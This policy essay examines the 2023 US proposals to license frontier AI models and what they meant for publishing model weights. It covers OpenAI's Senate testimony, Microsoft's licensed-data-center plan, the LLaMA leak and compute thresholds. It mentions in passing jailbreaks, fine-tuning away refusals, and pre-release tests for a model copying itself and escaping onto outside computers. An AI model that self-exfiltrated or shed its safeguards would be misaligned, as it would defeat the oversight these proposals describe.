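# The 2023 proposals to license frontier AI models and what they meant for releasing model weights

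## Model weights, hosted access and what a license is

Frontier AI licensing would require a company to get government permission before it trains or releases the most capable AI models. Between May and September 2023, OpenAI, Microsoft, a group of academic and industry researchers, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley each proposed a version of it in the United States. Congress enacted none of the four proposals. At the time, an American developer could train a model of any size and publish it online for anyone to download. Whether a licensed developer could still have done this depends on what a developer gives up by publishing a model and what kind of permission the government requires.

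The models at issue are usually called frontier models. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) use the term for highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power. They did not think any model then in use had capabilities that dangerous.

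### What a developer gives up with the weights

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Its developers write code that defines the model's structure, then run a long computation in which the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, and the training program adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) explain in *Untangling AI Openness* that a model's behavior depends largely on its weights, which store what it has learned, and not on the code alone.

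Weights are expensive to produce but easy to copy. According to Anderljung and colleagues, the most advanced models in 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars to create and vastly less to run. A model with 65 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

Most commercial developers keep that file on their own servers and offer hosted access, also called structured access. A person types into an app, or a program sends a request through an API (an interface for requests between machines), and only the answer comes back. Because every request passes through the developer's machines, the developer can monitor what people ask for and close the account of someone who misuses the service. When users find a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets around the model's safety training, the developer can patch the model or the filters around it, and the fix reaches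 everyone at once. The developer can also withdraw the model if it turns out to be worse than expected.

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's knowledge. Many sources from 2023 call this "open source", even where the training data and training code stay private. Nobel and colleagues write that after release the developer cannot enforce safeguards, patch the copies or prevent harmful uses. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on data they choose, which can add abilities or weaken its refusals. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing models while they run and finds that fine-tuning removes the enforcement controls inside the model, though controls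 on an outside platform can survive.

A model's capabilities can spread even when its developer offers only hosted access. Rivals commonly matched or improved on newly announced results within one to two years, according to Anderljung and colleagues. They also describe how Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to collect answers from one of OpenAI's hosted models and train another model to imitate ChatGPT, although the imitation fell short of the original. They call open release a potentially important public good, since it lowers the cost of using AI and lets academics study models they could never afford to train. But a developer that publishes its model's weights has to judge the model correctly beforehand, because it can't undo a mistake later as a host can.

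### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta tried an approach between the two. Its new family of language models, LLaMA, came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, here the same thing as weights). Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, on most benchmarks and could run on a single graphics chip. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), published on February 24, offered access to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. Meta would approve applicants case by case and release the models under a noncommercial license, "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

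"License" in that announcement means the terms on which an owner lets other people use its property, and no government was involved. OpenAI, Microsoft and the senators later proposed a very different kind of license, which is permission from the government.

Meta's arrangement lasted a week. On Friday, March 3, a link to the weights appeared on the message board 4chan, and copies spread by torrent, a method of file sharing in which users download from one another, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Meta replied that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and stood by its release strategy. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta also sent copyright takedown requests and that at least one repository on the code-hosting site GitHub went offline. Vice called the leak the first public one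 of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Blumenthal and Hawley later wrote to Meta about the leak.

Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position, with a model still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it. That may overstate the danger of this particular model. CyberScoop judged that using LLaMA for seriously harmful tasks would take a fair amount of technical skill, though using it for spam and disinformation would be easy. But Meta's control relied on promises from the people it had approved, and a single breach was enough to make the weights impossible to recall. Once copies are circulating, it makes little difference whether the developer published the weights, lost them or had them stolen.

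### Can the government say no before release?

In the 2023 proposals, a license is government permission that a developer must get before carrying out an activity, and that officials can refuse or later withdraw. The same documents mention several weaker tools, often in the same sentence as licensing. Unlike a license, these tools do not let the government block a model before its release.

Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on frontier AI regulation in the summer of 2023, describe a registry in which developers would report a model's training computation, design and test results, and their own security practices. Registration might even be a condition of legally selling or using the model, but the government could not stop a developer that filed the required information from going ahead, however alarming the information was. Whether mandatory testing amounts to licensing depends on who decides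 if the model can be released. Developers keep that decision if they only have to test a model for, say, hacking ability and report the results. But if the law forbids release until an official accepts the results, the testing requirement is effectively a license.

Under after-the-fact liability, a court or regulator acts once someone has broken a rule or caused harm. It can impose fines, name the offender publicly or, in bad cases, exclude them from the market. Anderljung and colleagues contrast this with licensing, which they call the more anticipatory and preventative approach. Liability may deter a careful company just as well as licensing, but it is much less effective once a model's weights are on thousands of hard drives.

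| Tool | What the developer must do | Can the government say no before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Report information about the model | No |
| Mandatory testing | Test the model and report the results | Only if release must wait for official acceptance |
| After-the-fact liability | Answer for harm or for a broken rule | No |
| License | Obtain permission first | Yes |

A scheme's label is a poor guide to how much it requires. The US Federal Select Agent Program, which Anderljung and colleagues cite as a precedent for control at the development stage, makes most people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins "register" with the government, but it also subjects them to security risk assessments, handling rules and inspections.

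Even people sympathetic to regulation doubted that licensing was ready in 2023. Toner and Fist thought a registry was feasible immediately but that requiring licenses to train models was premature. Practices for managing the risks of frontier models were immature, agencies lacked expertise, and burdensome rules might push developers toward systems the rules didn't cover.

A license could be required to train a model or to release it. A deployment license is permission to make a finished model widely available. It most resembles drug approval, where a company may develop a compound but cannot sell it until it has passed the required tests. A development license is permission to train the model at all. Anderljung and colleagues compare it to the special certificate that experimental aircraft need before anyone may test them. They give two main reasons for requiring one in addition to a deployment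 license: thieves can steal a model before its release, and developers often use a model internally or give it to contractors for testing long before launch. Conditions on a development license could include security against theft and a risk assessment before training begins.

If a license had been required only for wide deployment, Meta could have argued that it didn't need one to give LLaMA's weights to approved researchers. A development license with security conditions would have applied earlier, before Meta shared the weights.

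The government can also license either the company or the model. Bank regulators license the company. They approve and supervise the bank and can revoke its license, but they do not review every loan. Drug regulators approve each product. A licensed AI company might be free to decide which weights to publish, unless its license set conditions on publishing them, whereas if each model needed a license, an official would have to review every release. Under either approach, it remains unclear who, if anyone, needs permission for a copy that someone outside the company has downloaded and fine-tuned.

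Licensing is hardest to apply to open weights when officials revoke a license. The developer of a hosted model can end access by shutting down the service, but a developer that has published its weights can only take down its own download page, and copies that others have already downloaded will still work.

### Capability thresholds and compute thresholds

Each licensing scheme covers only some AI models, so it needs a trigger that determines which ones require a license. A capability threshold sets the trigger by what a model can do, such as guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. This comes closest to what a regulator cares about. But nobody can measure the abilities of a model that does not yet exist, and Anderljung and colleagues concede that no rigorous method could predict whether a planned model would have dangerous ones. This is a serious defect in the trigger for a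 development license, because a company has to know whether it needs permission before it starts training.

A compute threshold applies a rule to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for this approach. A developer can estimate the amount of computation from its training plan, and outsiders, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, can potentially check it without seeing the model's design. Training computation rises with cost, so small developers fall outside the rule without a special exemption. It also tracks capability, since researchers have found fairly regular "scaling laws" in which a model's prediction errors shrink as training computation grows.

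Computation, however, is an imperfect proxy for capability, and capability is an imperfect proxy for risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that compute thresholds should not define the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead. Heim and Koessler similarly argue that computation should serve as a first filter to pick out models for scrutiny, and that capability tests should then help to decide which safeguards a model needs. On that view, a compute threshold could determine which developers have to apply for a license, but it would be a bad reason for granting or refusing one.

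The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. For the usual kind of language model,

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token in training. Making a prediction takes about two, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four. (In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.) Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, tested the rule on Meta's later Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters. The formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%.

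The largest LLaMA of 2023 had 65.2 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives an estimated training compute of about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1/180 of the 10²⁶ FLOP that Anderljung and colleagues offered as an example of a threshold.

The amount of computation used in training can also be estimated from the chips. Touvron and colleagues reported using 2,048 of Nvidia's A100 processors for about 21 days. Each can perform at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so at full speed they would have performed 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations in total. The formula's answer implies that they ran at a little under half of that speed, and Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the normal range. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the number of days could therefore have roughly estimated the computation without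 examining the model. This is a large part of why computation appealed to people designing a license.

Any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated, though. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take less than 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. Anderljung and colleagues anticipated this and suggested a threshold that falls over time according to a formula. Heim and Koessler point out that regulators may also have reason to raise the threshold if models above it prove harmless.

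Improvements made after training add to the difficulty. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can help as much as using 5 to 20 times more computation in training, and that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the computation of the original run. Someone who downloads open weights may therefore improve the model with far too little computation to reach any threshold. Newer models can also gain ability by computing for longer when they answer. Ansari estimates that a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one design might need only 10²⁴ in another that computes for longer when it is used.

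A computation threshold also gives developers an incentive to undercount. Toner and Fist recalled that when American banks had to report transactions above $10,000, many customers split large sums into smaller ones, and they expected AI developers to find similar ways to count their computation so that it stayed below the threshold. They discussed other triggers, including benchmark scores and the number of users, and found none perfect. Erben and colleagues, writing two years later, would use the threshold mainly to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any given time.

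Governments have still used compute thresholds. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set one at 10²⁶ FLOP and the European Union's AI Act set one at 10²⁵. The American order has since been revoked, but the European threshold remains in force. Both thresholds triggered duties such as reporting and testing but did not require developers to get permission before release.

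### The proposals of 2023

- **May 16:** OpenAI's proposal at a Senate hearing
- **Late May:** Microsoft's plan for licensed models in licensed data centers
- **July:** the paper *Frontier AI Regulation*
- **September:** the Blumenthal–Hawley framework

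## OpenAI's proposal at the Senate hearing of May 16, 2023

Six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable AI models. Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee and Hawley was its senior Republican. The other two witnesses were Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies and was increasingly worried about AI, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them", according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush transcript from that day.

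Altman described the license several times, in writing and in answer to questions. His descriptions differ in how much power the license would give the government.

### From "licensing or registration" to a licensing agency

The written version of the proposal is the mildest. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a "crucial threshold of capabilities", with incentives for developers to comply. Developers of the most powerful models would test them before release, bring in outside testers and publish the results. A broad range of experts would help keep the standards current. Because Altman suggested licensing or registration, Congress could have followed his recommendation by setting up only a registry, which would have given officials no power to stop a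 release.

Altman dropped registration from the proposal in his opening statement. According to *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record of the hearing, he now proposed "a combination of licensing and testing requirements", though still only as something the government "might consider". Senator Lindsey Graham pressed him to go further, pointing out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Graham wanted a similar agency for AI that could issue and revoke licenses, and Altman agreed.

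Altman gave the fullest version of the proposal to Senator John Kennedy, who asked each witness which two or three rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman's first rule would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could withdraw licenses and would make sure that developers complied with safety standards. Before deployment, a model would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and escaping onto outside computers. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit the results against set scores.

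Under this version, officials could refuse permission before a release and revoke it afterwards. The proposal also seems to combine the approaches of bank and drug regulators, since the agency would license a developer's whole "effort" and each model would also have to pass its own tests.

Altman wanted the license to cover development as well as release, but he said little about what a developer would have to show before it started training. When Hawley asked about an open letter that called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, Altman replied that what mattered was audits and "safety standards that a model needs to pass before training". A model cannot be tested before it is trained, so Altman may have meant tests of its predecessor. The checks he described to Kennedy all need a finished model, so his proposal is much clearer about licensing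 deployment than about licensing development.

### Which models would need a license

Senator Mazie Hirono could not imagine a licensing scheme that would cover such a vast technology. Altman answered that the scheme was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities, and not for what models could do at the time. He said AGI might take a long time to arrive. This answer does not fit well with his earlier "yes" to Graham, who had asked about the tools OpenAI was already creating.

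Senator Jon Ossoff asked for a definition that Congress could write into a statute. Altman said the easiest threshold to set would be an amount of training computation, though he wasn't sure it was the best. He said the figure would have to change over time, coming down as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred capability thresholds, which he thought were harder to set but more accurate, and he left the choice of capabilities to Congress. When Ossoff pressed for examples, Altman first offered to follow up later, then suggested a model that can "persuade, manipulate, influence" people's behavior or beliefs, and a model that could help create novel biological agents. He gave no number for either kind of threshold.

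Persuasion was a strange choice of threshold for a rule that was supposed to exclude existing models. Earlier in the hearing, according to Hendrix's transcript, Altman had called the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade one of his greatest concerns, with an election due the next year. Marcus had cited a paper, not yet peer reviewed, which found that opinionated language models change their users' views. A rule covering any model able to influence a person's beliefs would therefore have applied to chatbots already on the market. A workable rule would have needed to specify a measurable degree of persuasion, which nobody at the hearing proposed.

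Altman was more consistent about whom he wanted to spare. He told Ossoff that a new law should not stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source models and researchers working at a smaller scale, and that less capable models could go ahead under "a different framework". When Senator Peter Welch asked what dangers a new agency might bring, Altman named two: it could slow American companies while China moved ahead, and it could impose a burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. He said "the regulatory pressure should be on us", and on Google and the few others in the lead. But he also said, without specifying the requirements, that open-source developers would still have to "comply with things", because a smaller model can also cause great harm.

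OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman wrote with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever and published six days after the hearing, made the exemption firmer. It argued that companies and open-source projects should be able to develop models "below a significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". The three men considered the risks of existing systems to be in line with those of other internet technologies. They were concerned about superintelligence, by which they meant future systems dramatically more capable than even AGI, and so further off than the models Altman had described to Hirono.

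For superintelligence, they wanted an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It would cover any project above a certain level of capability or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, restrict how widely developers deployed a model, and set requirements for keeping the model secure. Individual countries could adopt such rules first. At the hearing, Altman had told Durbin that the United States was well placed to lead because of the chip supply chain and American power over the companies involved.

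The testimony and the post would exempt open-source projects only on the assumption that their models will be less capable than the leading ones. An open project that crossed the threshold would need the same license as OpenAI, and no senator asked whether it could get one. The post's proposed powers to limit deployment and require security suggest that it would struggle. Publishing weights is the widest possible deployment, and requiring a developer to protect its weights from theft makes little sense if it may give them to everyone.

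### Withholding weights as a safety practice

Altman's written testimony also gives two reasons for keeping the weights of OpenAI's most capable models private. In the part on safety, he explains that offering these models through OpenAI's own services and an API lets the company monitor for misuse, act against it and keep adding safeguards. In the part on cybersecurity, he writes that OpenAI does this "in part to protect its intellectual property". He does not indicate which reason mattered more. The only other holder of the weights was Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and investor, which published its own licensing plan later that month.

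Altman gave Senator Amy Klobuchar an example of what monitoring can catch. Her staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place, and it wrote one that sent voters to a made-up address. Altman said that even where a single tweet like this is acceptable, OpenAI can detect someone generating a lot of them. A developer that had published its model's weights would not see any of these tweets.

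Altman did not ask Congress to make hosted access a condition of the license, but his scheme might still have required it in practice, depending on what the tests measured. According to the testimony, GPT-4 refused more than 99% of requests for content that OpenAI's policies disallow. That figure applies to the model as OpenAI trained it, and someone with the weights could fine-tune the refusals away. Officials would learn far more about an open release by testing the most dangerous things a model can do with its safeguards removed.

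Altman also told Ossoff that the law should limit both what a deployed model is capable of and "what it actually does". A developer of open weights could meet the limit on capability by publishing only models that stay harmless even after fine-tuning, but it would have no way to enforce a limit on what those models do once other people are running them.

The capability threshold that Altman preferred makes open release even harder. Suppose a model needs a license because it can help someone create a new pathogen. A company that hosts the model could argue that its filters and monitoring keep that ability out of users' reach. A developer that wanted to publish the weights could not argue this, and the finding that made a license necessary would also be the best reason to refuse one. A compute threshold would make open release easier, because the agency would examine every very large model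 and could let a developer publish one if it found no dangerous abilities.

### Product reviews and rules for uses

Marcus also wanted approval before release, but he took drug regulation as his model. A developer would present a safety case, an argument that its product's benefits outweigh the harms, and scientifically qualified outsiders would review it. He was mainly concerned with large-scale release, and told Kennedy that somebody "has to have their eyeballs on it" before a product reaches 100 million people. He would exempt research, and he thought a company might first release a product to a million or ten million people to find the problems. The agency he proposed would also monitor products after launch, with the authority to "call things back".

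Much of this proposal assumes that the developer keeps control of the model. A developer that hosts its model can limit access to a million users, but one that publishes the weights can't control how many people run them. It would need full approval before release, and the agency could not recall the copies afterward.

Marcus's example of a worrying product was Auto-GPT, an open-source program that gave AI systems access to the internet and to source code. OpenAI did not write it, but according to Marcus somebody built it a few weeks after OpenAI released plugins for ChatGPT. He thought an outside agency should demand reassurance about cybersecurity before such a product was released. Another difficulty is that he did not say whether OpenAI or the program's author would have had to provide that reassurance.

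Montgomery rejected licensing the technology in general. IBM wanted what it called precision regulation, which meant rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system and, for high-risk uses, assess its effects and test it for bias. She pointed out that a company that discriminates in lending or hiring is already responsible for it, whether a person or an AI tool made the decision. Under such rules a developer could publish its weights without asking permission, and the duties would fall on the bank or employer that used the model.

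Hirono objected that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so rules about uses would not be enough. Her objection is strongest for models with open weights, because the developer can't revoke access to a downloaded model. A bank can file an impact assessment and pay a fine, but someone using a downloaded model for fraud will not file anything.

Montgomery made some concessions during the hearing. She told Graham that she did not think a new agency was needed but that some AI tools might "potentially" need a license, and she later agreed with Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine a need for a specialized agency. She also accepted Senator Chris Coons's point that existing regulators lack resources and legal powers. Altman accepted some of her case. In his written answers to Kennedy that June, *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023), he noted that a wide range of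 existing laws already applied to OpenAI's products, and that work to adapt the rules had begun in medicine, education and employment.

### Would licensing protect the companies already in the lead?

When the leading company in a new market asks for licensing, people naturally suspect that it wants to keep competitors out. Marcus, sitting next to Altman, warned of regulatory capture, in which the rules do little except "keep out the little players" because only big companies can bear the cost. Hawley thought agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate. He suggested letting people sue AI companies instead, though he himself proposed licensing four months later. Blumenthal also worried that rules could help "the big guys to get bigger".

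The fullest defense of open models in the hearing record is a letter that Stability AI (2023) sent to Blumenthal and Hawley three days earlier. The company had helped create Stable Diffusion, an image generator with published weights, and had just released two small language models. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, argued that open models are safer in one respect, because researchers and officials can examine them, find risks and develop safeguards, whereas with a closed model they may have to trust the developer. He also argued that a bank that builds on an open model can audit it, train it further without showing customer data to an outside company, and avoid relying on a handful of suppliers. He compared open models to Linux, the open-source operating system that runs much of the internet, and warned that "overbroad rules could eliminate the open innovation" that the country needs.

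Altman had a different idea of openness. He told Booker that OpenAI was spreading the benefits of AI by letting many other companies build products on its API at low prices, with OpenAI's safeguards in place. This gives many people access to AI, but OpenAI still decides what they may do with it and what they pay, whereas Mostaque's bank would own its copy.

The letter could not respond to what Altman said at the hearing, and it does not discuss government licenses for AI models. It lists "licensing" among the ways to reduce risk that lawmakers should consider before regulation, but this probably means terms of use like those Stability AI attached to Stable Diffusion. Mostaque did suggest that cloud companies might report very large training runs to the government, and he accepted that "extremely powerful models may require additional safeguards", such as security guidelines for their developers.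 His position is fairly close to the registration option in Altman's written testimony, but far from the agency Altman described to Kennedy.

Altman's exemption is a good answer to the simplest form of the charge, because licensing on the terms he described would not have shut down the open-source developers of 2023. Stability AI's first language models had three billion and seven billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. Meta's largest LLaMA model used about 1/180 of the computation that Anderljung and colleagues gave as an example threshold. Altman also told Hirono that the license was not for anything models could do in 2023, in which case no open model of the time would have needed one.

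However, the exemption would have covered open developers only while their models stayed well behind the leaders', so they could not have competed for customers who wanted the best model available. The limit might also have tightened, since Altman expected a compute threshold to fall as algorithms improved. Suppose Congress had started at the example threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and lowered it by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, in line with the estimates of algorithmic progress cited earlier. The threshold would have reached the largest LLaMA model in just under five years at the slowest rate and about fifteen months at the fastest. Small companies and universities would eventually have needed a license for models they could afford to train, even if they weren't trying to compete at the frontier.

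This might still be the right policy, because a model that can help make a pathogen is just as dangerous when a small developer trains it. In a later statement to the Senate, Mark Surman of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, warned against letting a few dominant companies shape the field for their own benefit, but he did not think small companies or open-source developers should be exempt from binding rules.

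The more serious worry is who would write the standards. Altman told Hawley that he wanted to build on the standards OpenAI had developed for GPT-4. The company had already spent more than six months testing that model and had brought in outside experts to look for dangers, so a license with similar conditions would have required little extra work. A new agency would also have found it hard to set standards without the companies' help. Blumenthal warned that the companies would "run circles around" an agency that lacked its own scientific expertise. When Kennedy asked whether there were people qualified to administer the rules, Altman offered to send him recommendations.

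If those standards had included OpenAI's practice of monitoring users through an API, a developer that released its weights could not have met them. The testimony proposes a process in which many kinds of experts would set and update the standards, which might have prevented such a requirement. But it does not specify who would make the final decision or whether developers of open models would take part.

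## Microsoft's plan for licensed models in licensed data centers

Nine days after Altman's testimony, Microsoft endorsed his call for a licensing agency and proposed a second license, for the data centers that train and run the most capable models. Brad Smith, the company's president, announced the plan in Washington on May 25, 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Calls for a New US Agency and Licensing for AI* (2023). In *Governing AI*, a policy paper Microsoft published that day, Smith (2023) devotes about four pages to licensing. He calls the details "early ideas", but they are more specific than Altman's Senate testimony, especially about where a licensed model could run.

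### Applications, models and infrastructure

Smith describes AI as a stack of technologies, each built on the one below, and proposes different legal duties for three of its layers. Applications, such as ChatGPT, are at the top. The powerful models they use, such as GPT-4, are in the middle. The bottom layer is infrastructure, meaning the data centers where developers train and run the models.

For applications, Smith mostly wanted regulators to enforce existing law, which is close to the position Montgomery took for IBM. Agencies would need more AI experts, but in many areas Congress would not need to pass new laws.

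The other two layers would need new law and preferably a new agency. Developers of "highly capable" models and operators of the data centers would each need a license. OpenAI's staff in San Francisco, for example, developed GPT-4 on a supercomputer that Microsoft had built for them in Iowa, with more than 10,000 graphics chips, and other companies use the model through an API. If GPT-4 had needed a license, OpenAI would have answered to the agency for the model and Microsoft for the data center. A bank using the model for mortgages would have answered to its usual regulators.

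### What a developer would have to do

A developer would have to notify the regulator before starting a large training run. The developer would then assess the model for dangerous or "breakthrough" capabilities and have its own staff and outside experts test it extensively before release, with several checkpoints along the way. Smith did not say what would happen at a checkpoint or what results a model would need to pass. But his plan gives the regulator a role before training starts, a point Altman had left vague.

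The developer's duties would continue after release. How widely it could deploy the model would depend on the risks found in testing and on how well users and regulators could manage those that remained. Someone would also have to keep monitoring the model to make sure its safeguards worked and it stayed "under human control at all times".

Smith gave no number for the threshold. He suggested starting with training computation, which he considered a workable but imperfect proxy, and moving to a capability threshold "in short order". That threshold would cover capabilities with a bearing on safety or security, and also "new breakthroughs" that people ought to understand better before developers went any further. The second category is so broad that a model could need a license because its abilities had surprised people, before anyone had shown that they were dangerous.

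It is also unclear whether the plan covered any existing model. Smith wrote that he did not want to regulate "the rich ecosystem of AI models that exists today", only a small number at or near the frontier. Yet a page later he discussed "today's highly capable AI models", and "highly capable" was his term for the models that would need a license. Microsoft's license may therefore have applied immediately to the best existing models, whereas Altman had told Hirono that his was not meant for anything models could do in 2023.

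### Licensing the data centers

Smith proposed the second license mainly to help enforce the first. Highly capable models need huge amounts of computing power and specialized chips, so he saw the data centers that supply both as an effective point of control. To get a license, an operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and possibly comply with export controls. It would then have to protect the models from attackers and share intelligence about threats with the developer and the regulator.

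Operators would also have duties modeled on the "know your customer" rules in banking, which require banks to verify their customers' identities, assess the risk each customer poses and monitor transactions for signs of crime. Smith called his version for AI KY3C, short for know your cloud, know your customers and know your content. The last part, which meant labeling AI-generated material, has little to do with licensing.

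"Know your cloud" would require developers to know which data centers their models were running in. The "know your customers" duty could fall on the developer, the application provider or the cloud operator, depending on which of them dealt with the customer directly. Smith applied this duty only to "certain instances", such as sensitive uses of a model, and left open who would collect and keep the data.

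Cloud operators also rent computers to developers for training models. Smith suggested that operators could help regulators confirm that these developers had the right licenses, and could report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run. An operator could do this from its own rental records, without inspecting the model.

Microsoft's plan would work only while developers needed large data centers. Kahn (2023), in *Microsoft*, a Fortune article on the launch, pointed out that a startup called Together had proposed training large models on networks of idle computers, including people's laptops. A developer that trained a model this way would bypass the data centers and therefore the licensing system.

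### Could a licensed model run anywhere else?

The strictest wording is in a chart of the proposed rules. The government would set safety and security requirements for a model before its release, and then "license deployment for permitted uses in a licensed AI data center", with monitoring afterward. Running the model on an unlicensed machine would therefore fall outside the terms of its license.

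The rest of the paper is a little less definite. It says that AI systems controlling critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, should run "only in licensed AI infrastructure", but it never says "only" about highly capable models in general. Smith still expected developers to meet the duty to know their cloud by using "authorized and licensed AI datacenters". The natural reading is that all licensed models would have to run in licensed data centers, though Congress would have needed to write the rule more clearly.

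Suppose a developer passes every test and publishes its model's weights, and someone downloads them and runs the model on a private server, outside the licensed data centers. The developer does not know where this copy is running, so it cannot know its cloud. Running the model does not take a data center. A model the size of GPT-3, at two bytes per weight, takes up 350 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of five 80-gigabyte chips.

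Nobody can apply the customer rules to a downloaded copy either. The developer could check people's identities before letting them download the model, much as Meta vetted applicants for LLaMA, but it would learn nothing about anyone they passed the file to. No operator sees the requests, so nobody can monitor them or limit the model to permitted uses.

The developer would be in breach even if everyone who downloaded the model used it harmlessly, because the breach comes from where the model runs. Good test results would not change that unless the regulator waived the rule. Smith did not suggest a waiver, but he did say that controls on deployment should depend on a model's assessed risk, so an agency might have been able to justify one for a very large model that proved harmless.

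The plan allowed options between open release and a single host. A developer could have given its weights to several licensed cloud companies, and Smith allowed developers to build their own licensed data centers. Presumably a bank could also have held a copy if a regulator had licensed its data center. That would have given the bank some of the independence Mostaque wanted for banks, but at much greater cost.

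Smith may not have been thinking about large open models. Like Altman, he seems to have assumed that open models would stay below the threshold. He mentions open-source AI models only once, in a passage on university research, where he calls "new and smaller" ones important but expects other projects to need more computing power. For researchers who wanted to study the most advanced models, Microsoft offered access through an API. In a discussion of transparency, the paper mentions weights as an area where many experts believe "secrecy will be essential for security".

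### Microsoft's interest in the plan

Microsoft sold access to the kind of data centers that the plan would have required for highly capable models. It ran GPT-4 on Azure, its cloud platform, and had invested $10 billion in OpenAI. By the end of 2023 it had 24% of the global market for cloud infrastructure, second to Amazon's 31%, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported by Computer Weekly. A company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines does not need Azure, but under the plan it would have had to license those machines or rent licensed ones to run a highly capable model.

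On the day of the launch, Kahn reported fears of regulatory capture and noted that open-source models already competed with the hosted models of Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. He also thought that open-source developers probably couldn't meet the know-your-customer rules, since anyone can download their models and use them for almost anything. Microsoft had offered to help governments define the threshold and the conditions for getting a license.

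Smith anticipated part of this criticism. He wrote that licensed infrastructure for critical systems need not belong to "a hyperscale cloud provider such as Microsoft", and that developers of advanced models would have several vendors to choose from. That choice would prevent a Microsoft monopoly, but it would not much help a small company with one server, which would probably find it easier to rent from a licensed cloud than to apply for its own license. Being a large cloud provider did not by itself lead a company to support licensing, however. Google was also one, and in a policy paper that same month it asked existing regulators to update their rules but did not call for a new agency.

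Microsoft gave safety and accountability as its reasons. Smith argued that society should not rely on developers to restrain themselves, because some people would use AI as a weapon and others would underestimate its dangers. CNN (2023) reported that at the launch he also argued that law and democratic government had kept earlier technologies under control and could do the same with AI.

Smith's best argument was that, despite rigorous testing, Microsoft had sometimes discovered the limits of what a model could do only through "controlled releases with users". He used this to argue for regulation in general, but it is also a good reason to be cautious about publishing weights, because a developer cannot withdraw them when users find something the tests missed.

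### Microsoft's position in 2026

Smith (2023) supported licensing again in Senate testimony that September. By 2026 he was still calling for regulation, but his public remarks put more emphasis on tools other than licensing. In July he told Fortune that frontier models need assessment before release (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*). The month before, the Commerce Department had used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models over a cybersecurity risk. Smith thought the government was right to act but complained that export control was the only tool it had. He wanted rules that were not "heavy-handed" but had "enough of a touch that you can do what needs to be done".

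In October, Smith said on a BBC podcast that AI was less regulated than milk and washing machines (Leong, 2026, *Microsoft Pres Says Milk Is More Regulated Than AI*). He called for global rules that included an emergency brake (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*) and for a legal duty to write incident reports (The Jerusalem Post, *AI is less regulated than a carton of milk, Microsoft president warns*). That duty would be much weaker than a license, because an incident report comes after something has gone wrong. An emergency brake could be stronger, but a developer can apply one only to copies it controls. For example, the Commerce Department could get Anthropic's models off the market because Anthropic hosted them.

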